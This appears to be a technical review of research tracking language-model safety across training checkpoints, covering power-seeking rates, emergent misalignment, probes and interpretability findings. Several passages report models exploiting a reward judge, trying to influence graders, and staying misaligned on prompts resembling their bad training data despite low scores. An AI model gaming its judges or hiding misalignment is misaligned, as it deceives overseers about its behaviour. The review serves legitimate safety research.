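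The paper gives two sets of p-values for the fall in average scores from SFT to the final model. The abstract reports 0.015 for a paired t-test and 0.03 for a Wilcoxon test, while the main text reports 0.009 and 0.02. All four are one-sided, so they test only for a decrease. Since the worry about instrumental convergence is that training might cause an increase, a two-sided test would be more appropriate and would roughly double the values. The conclusion would probably still hold, with a little less confidence.

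### The judge and the length limit

The whole trajectory depends on GPT-4o's scores. As a check, the team had Gemini 2.0 Flash score the same answers. The two judges agreed on 75% of answers after SFT, 55% at step 200 and 88% at the end, and the team took the 88% agreement as support for the final result.

The agreement rates don't provide that support. At 10 of the 16 checkpoints, they equal exactly 100% minus the share of answers that GPT-4o flagged, and at the other six they are within three answers of that figure, as would happen if Gemini flagged almost nothing. The average gap between the two judges' scores is also nearly the same as GPT-4o's own average score at every checkpoint, as it would be if Gemini gave nearly every answer a zero. Gemini may be far more lenient, or something may have gone wrong when the team collected its scores. In either case, only GPT-4o's scores show the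 rise and fall.

The cut-off of 0.5 makes the trajectory look steeper. GPT-4o's average score rose from 0.30 after SFT to 0.42 at step 200, then fell to 0.22 in the final model. Between SFT and the final model, the average fell by about a quarter, while the share of flagged answers fell by more than half.

The limit of 1,024 tokens per response may matter more. Olmo 3 7B Think writes out its reasoning before it answers, and many responses could have hit the limit before reaching an answer, leaving GPT-4o to judge unfinished reasoning. If the reasoning grew longer during reinforcement learning, later checkpoints may have used more of their tokens restating the problem and reached fewer plans that GPT-4o could flag. The limit would then explain part of the decline, and retesting the DPO and final checkpoints with a much higher limit would show how much.

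Alparslan and colleagues also checked whether the wording of the prompts explains the result. They labelled 41 prompts as harmful in tone and 35 as neutral. Every checkpoint received the same prompts, so wording could affect the trajectory only if the model's reaction to it changed during training. They removed from the scores the pattern that best separated harmful from neutral prompts, and the average score at each of the 16 checkpoints stayed the same to three decimal places. This would happen automatically if the procedure centred the scores first and restored the averages afterwards, so the check may have been unable to detect an effect of wording. Separate trajectories for harmful and neutral prompts would be easier to interpret.

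For the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 Think, the team tested only the SFT and final checkpoints. The rate fell from 35.5% to 22.4%, with 17 answers no longer flagged and 7 newly flagged. This is weak evidence for the drop at a second model size (exact test, p-value about 0.06), and two checkpoints are too few to show a peak.

### Harmful requests across the Olmo 3 stages

*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) tests twelve versions of Olmo 3 7B on harmful requests from two public safety benchmarks, with 436 prompts from SORRY-Bench and 1,200 from AILuminate. It measures how often the final answer gives real help with the request. This differs slightly from counting refusals, because an evasive or useless answer also counts as safe.

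The twelve versions don't form one trajectory. Think and Instruct, the version that answers without long reasoning, are separate branches from the same base model, each with three stages:

| Branch and benchmark | SFT | DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think, SORRY-Bench | 8.9% | 12.2% | 7.6% |
| Think, AILuminate | 13.8% | 18.2% | 15.3% |
| Instruct, SORRY-Bench | 3.0% | 5.3% | 3.9% |
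| Instruct, AILuminate | 4.8% | 8.9% | 9.8% |

In both branches, the share of unsafe answers rose during DPO. It then fell during reinforcement learning, except in the Instruct branch on AILuminate. The Think results resemble the trajectory of power-seeking answers, but both studies tested the same DPO checkpoint, so they aren't independent evidence about DPO. Across the two studies, this checkpoint was less safe than the one before it on two kinds of prompt.

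Latif and colleagues allowed the Think models 12,000 tokens per response, nearly twelve times the limit in the power-seeking study. Their main judge was Claude Haiku 4.5, but they also scored SORRY-Bench with the benchmark's own judge model. Under the second judge, the Think branch went from 34.9% to 46.3% and back to 34.6%. These rates are roughly four times as high as those from Claude Haiku 4.5, but they rise and fall in the same way.

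The team also ran the Instruct SFT checkpoint twice with the same greedy settings. Only 63% of the SORRY-Bench responses and 55% of the AILuminate responses were identical, and the unsafe rates differed by 0.9 and 0.6 percentage points. Tiny rounding differences between runs can change which token is chosen when two are nearly tied. The unsafe rates rose by 2.3 to 4.4 points during DPO, well above the difference between the two runs. Between Think's SFT and final checkpoints, the rate fell by only 1.3 points on one benchmark and rose by 1.5 on the other, so it's unclear whether the finished model is any safer than the SFT checkpoint.

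Five of the other versions are RL-Zero models, which went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The base model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of the SORRY-Bench prompts, compared with 10.3% for the model trained on instruction following and 55.7% for the one trained on general tasks. Reinforcement learning can evidently make a model more or less safe, depending on the choice of tasks and rewards.

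Missing answers can also be wrongly counted as safe. VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model from another developer, produced a final answer to only 63.8% of the AILuminate prompts, and 18.3% of those answers were unsafe. Counting the missing answers as safe would have lowered the unsafe rate to 11.7%, even though the model was no more likely to refuse. In a training run where more and more responses hit the limit, the same mistake would make the model appear to become steadily safer.

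*Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) gives a clearer view of DPO, using versions of OLMo 2 1B. The versions differed in the last stretch of pretraining, where one of them received safety data, and then went through identical SFT and DPO with three seeds. Refusals of harmful requests declined over the DPO checkpoints. To check whether the models were refusing less often or just wording their refusals differently, the researchers regenerated the answers and scored them with a trained classifier as well as their original detector, which looks for typical phrases. They also tracked capability over the same checkpoints. Since the later stages were identical, they could attribute the remaining differences between versions to the pretraining data.

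*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) measured how strongly Olmo 3's assessment of a source depends on whether the description of the source's methods makes sense. The score was 0.44 after SFT, 0.39 after DPO, and 0.53 and 0.61 after two rounds of RLVR. The paper calls this improvement monotonic, but the score fell at DPO. A similar score for noticing made-up statistics stayed between 0.02 and 0.06 throughout. With about 7,680 trials per stage, the margins of error were only about 0.02 to 0.03, so post-training apparently did very little to help the model notice made-up statistics.

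Reinforcement learning can also make a model worse at tasks it isn't rewarded for. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) followed the RL-Zero model trained on code over 2,400 steps. The model's accuracy at recalling obligations from its context fell from 0.59 to 0.51 in the hardest condition described. The result comes from one training branch, and without a second branch trained on other tasks, it's hard to tell whether the code rewards caused the decline.

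### Predicting what reinforcement learning will amplify

In the Tülu 3 experiments, Murray and colleagues couldn't predict which habits would grow or fade during later training. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) proposes a formula for predicting this from measurements taken just before reinforcement learning begins. Beam is an open-weight model that uses about 23 billion of its 501 billion weights for each token.

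Reflection AI trained Beam with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). GRPO samples a group of answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average, as RLVR generally does. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.

Suppose that a behaviour appears in a share π of the answers, and that answers with it earn rewards g standard deviations higher than those without it. The advantages in a group average zero, so answers with the behaviour have an average advantage of (1 − π)g, and the others have −πg. Each kind of answer affects the model in proportion to how often it turns up. With every batch, the behaviour therefore gains κηπ(1 − π)g in log-weight, where κη is a constant for the training recipe, and the alternatives lose the same amount. The log-odds L of the behaviour change at the rate

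$$\frac{dL}{dt}\approx 2\kappa\eta\, g\,\pi(1-\pi)$$

A behaviour becomes more common if g is positive, becomes less common if g is negative, and stays about as common as it was after SFT if g is near zero. The idea comes from population genetics, where g would be the selective advantage of a gene. The team estimates π and g from a few dozen groups of answers at step 0, and κη from one completed run.

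The factor π(1 − π) makes rare behaviours slow to change, because the model hardly ever samples them. If g stays constant, a behaviour that starts at 1% takes about eight times as long to reach 50% as one that starts at 10%. For the behaviour that starts at 1%, the rise from 1% to 10% takes 88% of that time. Someone tracking it would see an almost flat line followed by a steep rise, even though the reward never changed.

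The published test of the formula is mostly about rewards. A related equation predicts how much each component of the reward will rise, and over 318 training runs its predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains. The correlation was 0.46 for a simpler predictor, the reward the model would get if only the best of several attempts counted. The equation therefore explains about 62% of the variance in the gains, compared with about 21% for the simpler predictor.

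Reflection AI reports that the formula correctly predicted whether misbehaviours would grow or shrink under different reward functions. This is much easier than predicting the size of the change, because the direction depends only on the sign of g. A correct prediction shows that the reward still favoured the same thing later as at step 0, but not that the formula can predict a rise from 2% to 20%. The team found the predictions useful for changing rewards and filters to reduce habits such as unnecessary formatting.

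Very rare behaviours are hard to predict because they may not appear in the sample. In 40 groups of 16 answers, a behaviour with a true rate of 0.1% has about a 53% chance of never appearing. The estimate of π would then be zero, and the formula would predict that the behaviour never becomes more common. Reflection AI had a similar problem when it wanted Beam to decline questions it couldn't answer. The model rarely did so at first, so the team added examples to the SFT data so that reinforcement learning would have some of these responses to reward.

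The formula also applies only to behaviour that appears in the training answers. Olmo 3's mathematics and coding prompts offer few chances for power-seeking, so they would provide little data for estimating its g. Yet the rate of power-seeking answers fell from 38.2% after DPO to 11.8% at the end of RLVR. If the length limit doesn't explain that fall, training on some prompts changed behaviour on quite different ones, which the formula can't predict.

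### Emergent misalignment

Training on narrow examples can also have broad harmful effects. Betley and colleagues showed in 2025 that models fine-tuned on insecure code began to give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment (recounted in Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026, *An Emergent Mirage*). Fine-tuning on bad medical advice or risky financial advice has a similar effect.

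A common test for misalignment uses eight harmless questions. Researchers sample 50 answers to each, and a judge model rates every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The coherence threshold keeps gibberish out of the count, but a model can then appear to become safer across checkpoints when it is actually losing the ability to write clearly.

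The 400 answers also give less information than 400 answers to different questions would. If 20% of them are misaligned, the standard error is 2 percentage points when all the answers are independent, but about 6.6 points when answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.2. The larger error matters most for claims about how misaligned the model is in general, since comparisons between checkpoints use the same questions.

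*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) argues against reducing emergent misalignment to one rate. A single rate captured the overall size of the change reasonably well, but models with similar rates can misbehave in quite different ways, and a low rate can hide a large shift in one behaviour. Coherence declined in every fine-tuned model, and some models also lost capability, which can look like a change in values when only the misalignment rate is measured. Only one person checked the judge's labels, so the exact mix of misbehaviour in each model is less certain than the general finding that the mix varies. These results are a reason for checkpoint studies to plot several behaviours separately, alongside coherence and an ordinary capability test.

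Rao and colleagues also tested their fine-tuned models on StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests, and found little sign of misalignment there. The models gave harmful answers to innocent questions without becoming much more willing to help with harmful ones, so tracking only refusals would have missed nearly all of the effect.

### Does hallucination come before malice?

Tracking behaviours separately can show which changes first. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Park, Chauhan and Liu (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on normal, mildly misaligned and strongly misaligned versions of medical and mathematical data. They saved a checkpoint every two steps, for a total of 210 to 281 per run. GPT-4.1-mini scored each checkpoint's answers for hallucination (making up facts) and "evil" (the intention to harm or manipulate people).

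In the medical runs with misaligned data, the hallucination score began to climb at step 2 and reached about 95 out of 100, while the evil score began to rise only at steps 14 to 16. In the mathematics runs, the hallucination score rose above 60 while the evil score stayed close to zero. Park and colleagues suggest using hallucination as an early warning, since developers could stop or correct training before malicious behaviour appears.

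The abstract of *Emergent Misalignment* gives a warning period of 18 to 22 checkpoints, which is doubtful because steps 14 to 16 are only the seventh and eighth checkpoints. A lead of 18 checkpoints would mean that hallucination began to rise before training started. Counting from step 2, the lead is six or seven checkpoints, or at most 14 steps. By step 20, the evil score had reached 31 with the mildly misaligned data and 47 with the strongly misaligned data, which leaves very little time to intervene.

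Some of the lead could arise because the two scores rise to different levels. Suppose both start rising together and climb steadily for 20 checkpoints, one to 95 and the other to 40. The first passes 10 points after about two checkpoints and the second after five, even though neither behaviour came first. Comparing when each score reaches half of its own maximum would remove this effect.

The order is also less surprising than the term "early warning" suggests. If the misaligned medical examples contain false claims, a model trained on them learns directly to make false claims, whereas malice has to generalise from the examples to other situations. Hallucination would also have given a false alarm in the mathematics runs, where no malice followed. The study makes a good case for scoring behaviours separately at closely spaced checkpoints, but it doesn't establish a general order, because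 it covers one model and two subjects and reports no repeats with other seeds.

### Realignment and response length

Other researchers had reported that a little good data quickly reverses emergent misalignment. Rao and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct in three phases, on bad, then good, then bad financial advice. In another run, they started with good advice, then used bad, then good again. They used 6,000 questions, each with a safe and an unsafe answer. They trained the model with LoRA, a method that trains small matrices added to the model and leaves its original weights unchanged.

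Misalignment rose quickly when the team first trained the model on bad advice. It fell sharply within the first five steps of training on good data, or 40 examples, and stayed low even when the team trained the model on bad advice again. Taken at face value, this would mean that brief training on good data both removes misalignment and prevents it from returning.

The team then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the unsafe ones. They rewrote the safe data so each answer was about as long as its unsafe counterpart and repeated the experiment. This time, the second round of bad advice made the model misaligned again, and the apparent rapid realignment largely disappeared. Rao and colleagues still reproduced emergent misalignment, and their main correction concerns how quickly and permanently good data removes it.

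It isn't clear why length had this effect. Longer answers contain more tokens, so 40 long examples may amount to more training than 40 short ones. The judge may also rate longer answers as better aligned, or the model may have learned to write long, cautious answers to everything. Plotting average response length at each checkpoint would help separate these explanations, and it takes almost no extra work because the answers have already been generated. The scores did fall, but it would have been a mistake to attribute the fall to the safe content of the examples.

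Rao and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is more brittle than earlier work implied. That seems fair for the training data they studied, but *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that a low misalignment score can make a model look safer than it is. The researchers tried three common remedies: mixing harmless data into the bad data, fine-tuning afterwards on helpful and harmless answers, and inoculation prompting, where the training prompts ask for the bad behaviour so that the model is less likely to show it unasked. All three could reduce misalignment on standard questions, but when a prompt resembled the bad training data, the models could still be as broadly misaligned as those without any remedy.

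Misalignment measured on the eight standard questions could fall to zero across checkpoints while remaining easy to trigger with other prompts. Anyone testing whether later training has removed a harmful habit should therefore also use prompts that resemble the data that caused it, at every checkpoint. If misalignment falls on the general questions but not on these prompts, the model has learned to show the behaviour mainly when a prompt resembles that data.

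### Developers' tests during training

Developers can test a checkpoint while there is still time to change the rest of the run. Reflection AI describes doing this for the alignment teacher, one of two specialised models whose behaviour it later combined in Beam. The team kept the runs short and had people evaluate the model regularly, so that it could adjust rewards when the model began to pursue one goal at the expense of another. For example, the team had scored factual answers on five levels, from confidently correct to wrong. After the model learned to exploit a weakness in the judge, the team replaced this scheme with three levels: 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for declining to answer and 0 for a wrong answer.

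During training on office-type tasks, a separate judge checked answers for shortcuts, such as unsupported claims about sources or attempts to influence the grader. Any answer in which it found one received no reward. The team later inspected saved work for shortcuts the judge had missed.

Once a judge's verdict affects the reward, its scores become harder to use as a measurement. If the rate of detected shortcuts falls from 10% to 1%, the model may be taking fewer shortcuts, or it may have learned ones the judge doesn't detect. The later inspections help distinguish these cases, and so would a second judge that has no influence on the reward.

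The reward curve is a poor substitute for a test of behaviour. Latif and colleagues tried to make VibeThinker-3B safer with three training methods. GRPO achieved the highest average reward during training, 0.855, against 0.793 and 0.784 for two versions of evolution strategies, which make random changes to the weights and favour those that score well. But on 200 separate test prompts, GRPO lowered the unsafe rate the least, from 15.4% to 15.2%, while the better of the other two lowered it to 9.9%. GRPO had a different and larger set of training prompts, so the rewards aren't strictly comparable.

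During training, all three methods also used a system prompt that told the model to refuse harmful requests. The regular checks on validation prompts kept that instruction, so the validation scores measured the model's behaviour only with the instruction present. The final test left it out because users of an open model can't be relied on to add it.

Latif and colleagues acknowledge that they had already used the same 200 test prompts to evaluate earlier experimental runs, and that the results led them to train for longer. Reusing prompts this way makes the test results slightly too favourable, because developers keep the settings that happened to do well on them. Developers who test dozens of checkpoints face the same problem on a larger scale, so it makes sense to use one set of prompts to guide the run and keep another unused until the run ends.

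## Checking outputs against internal measurements

Researchers who have a model's weights can measure its internals as well as test its outputs, and in some experiments they have done both at the same checkpoints. In several, the network changed internally well before its outputs did. In others, the outputs gave the first sign of a change, or the internal measurement was less informative than it seemed.

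### Grokking

In grokking, a network memorises its training examples, fails on new ones for a long time, and then quite suddenly gets those right too. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied this in a one-layer transformer trained on addition modulo 113, where sums start again from 0 at 113 (so 100 + 20 gives 7). They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. Training accuracy soon reached 100%, but test accuracy stayed low until about 10,000 passes through the training data, then rose to nearly 100%.

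The team worked out how the finished network adds. It places each number on a circle, so that adding becomes a rotation. At a frequency w = 2πk/113, the number a becomes the pair cos(wa), sin(wa), and later layers combine two numbers with a school identity:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb)-\sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

The score for a possible answer c depends on cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is correct. A single slow wave barely separates neighbouring answers. With k = 1, the correct answer scores 1 and an answer that is off by one scores 0.998. The network therefore adds waves at five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and an answer that is off by one scores about −2.

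This formula explained 95% of the variance in the network's logits, the raw scores it converts into probabilities. Removing the five key frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved it.

Nanda and colleagues then applied two new measures to the earlier checkpoints. The restricted loss is the loss when the network can use only the key frequencies, and it falls as the general method develops. The excluded loss is the loss without those frequencies, and it rises as the network comes to depend on them. Both changed steadily before test accuracy jumped. The team divides training into memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup. The general method develops during circuit formation. Test accuracy jumped during cleanup, when weight decay, a constant pressure towards smaller weights, removes the memorised solution. *A Toy Model of Universality*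 (2023) explains that until then the memorised solution acted as noise that spoiled the general method's answers.

Someone who tracked only test accuracy would therefore date the learning too late. But the team found the key frequencies in the finished network, so these measures are better for explaining a past transition than for forecasting a future one. Another network may use different frequencies, which would require a new analysis. The key frequencies also appear in the logits, so once researchers have identified them through internal analysis, they can filter the logits for all 12,769 pairs in much the same way without examining the network's internals.

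### When outputs lag behind

He and colleagues found a similar delay in language models. The readout, which produces a model's final scores, has a row of weights w for each token. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model whose last internal state (its hidden state) is h prefers "are" to "is" if

$$h\cdot(w_{\text{are}}-w_{\text{is}})>0$$

Suppose a plural subject gives the hidden state h = (0, 3) and a singular one gives (0, −3), while the difference between the two rows is (1, 0). The hidden state separates singular from plural perfectly, but its dot product with the difference is zero in both cases. If training changes the difference to (1, 1), the dot products become 3 and −3, although the hidden states haven't changed.

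To measure what the hidden states contain, the team trained probes, which are small classifiers that predict a label (here, singular or plural) from a network's activations. In Pythia 6.9B, the probe was nearly always right by step 512, when the model's own choice between the two verb forms was still at chance. Control probes that used only the words of the prompt or random numbers stayed near chance, so the result didn't come from the classifier alone.

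The team also combined the hidden states of one checkpoint with the readout of another. For Pythia 1B at step 1,000, using the final checkpoint's readout raised accuracy on verb agreement from 80.0% to 92.5%. However, accuracy fell to 56.6% when the team first rotated the final readout to match the step-1,000 readout as closely as possible, so the gain is hard to interpret. The results for ordinary text are more reliable. The step-1,000 readout lowered the loss on step-256 hidden states by 1.50 nats per token, which makes the correct token about 4.5 times as probable. In all nine languages tested, at least one later readout did better than the checkpoint's own, even after such a rotation.

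Dates based on outputs may therefore be too late during roughly the first 1% of Pythia's pretraining, when many of the changes described earlier take place. Later in training, a checkpoint's own readout or a neighbouring one works best, so the problem hardly affects studies of post-training. The probes also tested only choices between two options, so they give little evidence about when a model could have written a whole sentence. The output date is still the right one for determining when users would have noticed a difference.

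### Suppressing an attention pattern

An internal change that comes before a behaviour may or may not be a cause of it. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) tested for a causal link by interfering with the training of models that fill in missing words in a sentence. These models contain attention heads, components that determine which other words the model draws on when it processes a word. During training, some heads came to focus on grammatically related words, such as the object of a verb. The researchers measured this by checking how well the attention matched the sentence's grammatical structure.

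The pattern appeared abruptly, as the loss fell steeply. It then levelled off while the loss kept falling and scores on grammar tests rose. Both changes remained abrupt under continuous metrics, so the scoring rule didn't cause them.

Chen and colleagues then added a penalty for the pattern to the training objective. Models trained with the penalty throughout didn't develop the usual grammatical abilities, which supports the view that these abilities depend on the pattern. But suppressing the pattern only briefly, early in training, led to a better final model. The researchers suggest that the pattern competes with other useful strategies, which can develop if the pattern appears later.

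This is much stronger evidence than the order of events, because the researchers changed the pattern itself. But the penalty may also have interfered with other things those heads do.

### An output measure that found the change first

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) starts with an output measure and then examines the model's internals. The measure is the average loss on the 500th token of a text minus the average loss on the 50th. As with the artificial n-gram text, a model that uses context well should predict later tokens better. If the loss is 3.0 nats at the 50th token and 2.6 at the 500th, the score is −0.4.

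In models with at least two layers, the score fell sharply within a short stretch of training. The researchers used this drop to choose which checkpoints to examine, and found that induction heads formed in the same stretch. These are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of whatever followed it. If "Mrs Dursley" has already appeared in a text, an induction head makes "Dursley" more likely after the next "Mrs".

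The change didn't coincide with any scheduled change in the learning rate or weight decay, and it also happened when the team trained some small models on other data. The researchers compared the model's token-by-token predictions before and after the change on the first paragraph of a Harry Potter novel. After the change, the model was worse at predicting the next token when the current one had appeared earlier in the text but had been followed by something different. A copying mechanism would make this mistake, so the outputs supported the internal explanation in some detail. The team also disabled individual heads in small models and measured the effect, but for large models the evidence was mostly that the internal change and the change in outputs happened together.

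*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) studied small transformers and cut the direct connection between the first layer's heads and the output. In the finished network, accuracy fell by only 0.01 percentage points, to 99.98%, but at earlier checkpoints those heads had helped reduce the loss. A component's role can change during training, so an experiment on the final checkpoint doesn't settle what the component did earlier.

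*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) derives from a simplified model that the time until an induction head forms grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the length should make the head take about four times as long to form. This prediction came from studying weights, but outputs alone would be enough to test it in other models.

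### Phases that the loss doesn't reveal

Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, measured how many directions a model's hidden states use. They took the hidden state at the last token of many texts and computed the share p<sub>i</sub> of the total variance that lies along each principal direction. The effective rank is

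$$\text{RankMe}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big)$$

Effective rank is 4 when four directions each hold 25% of the variance, and about 1.2 when one direction holds 97% and the other three hold 1% each.

In OLMo 2 and Pythia models, the effective rank fell quickly, rose to two or three times its low point, and then fell again, while the loss decreased almost steadily. The first fall coincided with the learning-rate warm-up, so it may be due more to the schedule than to what the models were learning about language.

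Output measures other than the loss did change with the phases. During the initial collapse, models wrote repetitive text that ignored the context. Li and colleagues also compared Pythia's probabilities with those of a predictor that looks up the longest matching context in the training corpus. On questions from TriviaQA, 72% of the matches were at most four tokens long, so the comparison mainly tests short phrases. Agreement with the predictor peaked late in the expansion phase, and accuracy on TriviaQA rose mostly in the final phase. Michaelov and colleagues had also found phases from outputs alone, by comparing them with n-grams.

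This link between outputs and internals is closer than the possible match between output and weight changes that Arnold and colleagues reported for Pythia, but it is still a correlation. One of the team's own experiments, on Pythia 1B, gives a reason for caution. Removing the ten directions with the most variance left accuracy on SciQ, a set of science questions, almost unchanged (83.8% before and 84.9% after), while keeping only those ten reduced it to 22.5%, about the level of guessing. The directions that weigh most in the effective rank therefore contributed very little to accuracy on this test.

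The phases continued after pretraining. In a Tülu model, SFT and DPO expanded the range of directions, while RLVR contracted it and made the model's answers less varied. A researcher could detect this loss of variety by sampling many answers to each prompt. The contraction found by the internal measure may explain it.

### The same answers from different algorithms

Networks can also reach the same answers in different ways. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of one-layer network on addition modulo 59. The standard transformer added by rotation, much as in the grokking study, using a method the researchers call the Clock. The other network had fixed attention, which made it hard to multiply two inputs, as the Clock requires. It learned the Pizza method instead, which takes the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle and determines which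 slice of the circle it lies in.

The two methods give different scores to an answer c:

$$Q_{\text{Clock}}=\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

$$Q_{\text{Pizza}}=\left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

On a 12-hour clock, 4 + 4 and 1 + 7 both make 8. The Clock gives the right answer a score of 1 in both cases. The Pizza gives it a score of 1 for 4 + 4 but 0 for 1 + 7, because 1 and 7 are opposite each other and their midpoint is the centre of the circle, which is in no slice. The trained network compensates by using several circles, on which different pairs are opposite.

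If both networks answer all 59² = 3,481 possible questions correctly, nobody can tell them apart by their answers, but the scores behind those answers differ. Zhong and colleagues took the scores of the correct answers and divided their average spread among pairs with the same difference a − b by their spread over all pairs. A result near zero means that the difference largely determines the score, as in the Pizza algorithm. The result was 0.17 for the fixed-attention network and 0.85 for the standard one. Someone with access only to the output probabilities could compute a very similar measure, for example by comparing the correct answer's log-probability with the average over all the answers.

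The researchers also used gradients to measure whether the two inputs affected the score in the same way, as the Pizza algorithm requires. The similarity was 99% in the fixed-attention network and 33% in the standard one. When the two measures conflicted, the researchers relied on the output pattern to identify the Pizza and used the gradients mainly to rule out the Clock. In this case, outputs were good evidence about an algorithm, but only because someone had worked out what pattern each algorithm would produce.

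*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the different solutions are versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. Whether two networks work "differently" depends partly on how detailed the description is. Someone testing them needs enough detail to predict where their outputs will differ, such as on nearly opposite numbers.

### What a probe can show

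In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026), researchers from the University of Washington and Anthropic measured how well probes can tell true statements from false ones in OLMo 3. In each pair of statements, only the answer differs. For example, one says that Bruce Darnell served in the United States Army and the other says the Marine Corps. The probe error is the chance that the probe ranks a random true statement and a random false one the wrong way round, so guessing gives 0.5. With a million labelled training examples, the errors were:

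| Checkpoint | OLMo 3 7B | OLMo 3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Early in stage 1 (step 10,000 for 7B, 15,000 for 32B) | 0.286 | 0.177 |
| End of stage 1 | 0.151 | 0.103 |
| End of stage 2 | 0.105 | |
| Released base model | 0.111 | 0.072 |

The probe's error nearly halved between step 10,000 and the end of the first stage in the smaller model, and it fell further in the later stages. This could mean that the model came to represent truth more clearly, or just that it had learned more facts, since no probe can recover a fact that the model lacks. Comparing the probabilities the model gave to the two statements in each pair at the same checkpoints would help distinguish these explanations. If its preference for the true statement improved at the same rate, the probe would add little to what the outputs already show.

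A probe's error also depends on how many labels it was trained on. With only 1,000 labels, the error for the released 7B model was about 0.21 instead of 0.111. A curve over checkpoints is meaningful only if every probe was trained on the same number of labels.

Finding information with a probe also doesn't establish that the model uses it. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* gave Pythia 1.4B prompts that assigned a task to each of six names and then asked for one name's task. At step 1,000, the model got 330 of 400 prompts wrong, and a probe found the correct task in 75 of those cases (23%, compared with 17% for guessing among the six). At the final checkpoint, the model got 272 wrong, and a probe found the correct task in 225 of those (83%). These results alone don't establish that the model knew the answer and failed to express it.

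The paper shows that a probe of a model's hidden state can be more accurate than the model's top answer even when the outputs contain the same information. For example, a model choosing between answers A and B might always give A a score of 0, and give B a score of −1 when B is right and −2 when A is right. The model always chooses A, so it is wrong whenever B is right. A probe could identify the right answer every time, but so could anyone who looked at B's score.

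To check this in Pythia, the paper compared classifiers trained on the final hidden state with classifiers trained on the scores of the possible answers. On the final checkpoint's errors, the hidden-state classifiers did not do detectably better. With new prompt wording and only about 20 training examples per answer, both kinds of classifier identified the correct task in fewer than one in five of these cases. The test was therefore weak, but its results don't support the idea that information was lost at the last step.

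An intervention can provide better evidence. In the paper, researchers pushed the model's hidden state towards the answer that the probe had found, then ran the remaining layers. This lowered overall accuracy from 25.5% to 23.8% at step 8,000 but raised it from 32.3% to 75.3% at the final checkpoint. The model could already respond to such a push at step 8,000, because pushing it towards the correct answer, which the researchers supplied, repaired 239 of 298 errors. Pushing it towards the probe's answer repaired only 56. Part of the later improvement may therefore have come from a better probe. Even at the final checkpoint, a successful push shows only that a direction in the hidden state can change the answer, not that the unmodified model relies on it.

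### Comparing internal measures across checkpoints

A prompt and a scoring rule can stay the same throughout a run, but the internal states that a probe reads keep changing, as they did in the PolyPythias runs. If researchers train a probe at one checkpoint and apply it unchanged to later ones, its accuracy may fall because the information has moved, even if none has been lost. If they train a new probe at every checkpoint, they can follow the information, but each result then comes from a slightly different probe.

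This is less of a problem when the checkpoints are close together. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) used probes to predict benchmark performance at four checkpoints of Olmo 3 Instruct. In the four comparisons with complete results, probes trained at checkpoint 100 scored within about 0.013 of those trained at checkpoint 400 when both were tested on checkpoint 400.

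Over longer stretches of training, probe accuracy can reach its ceiling early and stay there even if the network keeps changing. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) proposes fragility as a complementary measure for this situation. Wu and Wei instead plot the remaining error on a logarithmic scale, which makes a fall from 0.02 to 0.01 as visible as one from 0.20 to 0.10.

Researchers also have to choose where in the network to measure. In Qwen2.5 models, Wu and Wei's probes for truth worked best between 64% and 80% of the way through the layers, and never at the last layer. Comparing architectures is harder still, because measures based on attention heads don't apply to models such as Mamba and RWKV.

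A poor choice of internal measure can also make a simple mechanism look complicated. Earlier researchers found that networks trained on multiplication modulo a prime seemed to use all frequencies at once. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), this was because the researchers had used the frequencies that suit addition. Multiplication modulo a prime can be rewritten as addition of exponents. Every non-zero number modulo 7 is a power of 3, for instance, so 2 × 6 becomes 3² × 3³ = 3⁵, which is 5. When the paper analysed the networks using these exponents, it found that only a few frequencies mattered and that the method was again addition by rotation.

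Researchers usually rely on a model's behaviour to judge whether an internal measure is meaningful. Nanda and colleagues confirmed the key frequencies by removing them and measuring performance, and Chen and colleagues used grammar scores to judge how important the attention pattern was. Internal evidence is therefore rarely independent of output tests, and if the tests are poor, the interpretation of the internals will be too.

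### When two checkpoints agree on every test

Testing two checkpoints on a list of prompts can't rule out differences on other prompts. Researchers can test all 3,481 possible sums, but they can't test every possible language prompt, so they have to rely on samples. If two checkpoints behave alike on 1,000 prompts drawn at random from some source, researchers can be 95% confident that they differ on fewer than about 0.3% of prompts from that source. That would still allow up to about 3,000 differences in a million such prompts, and the calculation doesn't apply to other kinds of prompts.

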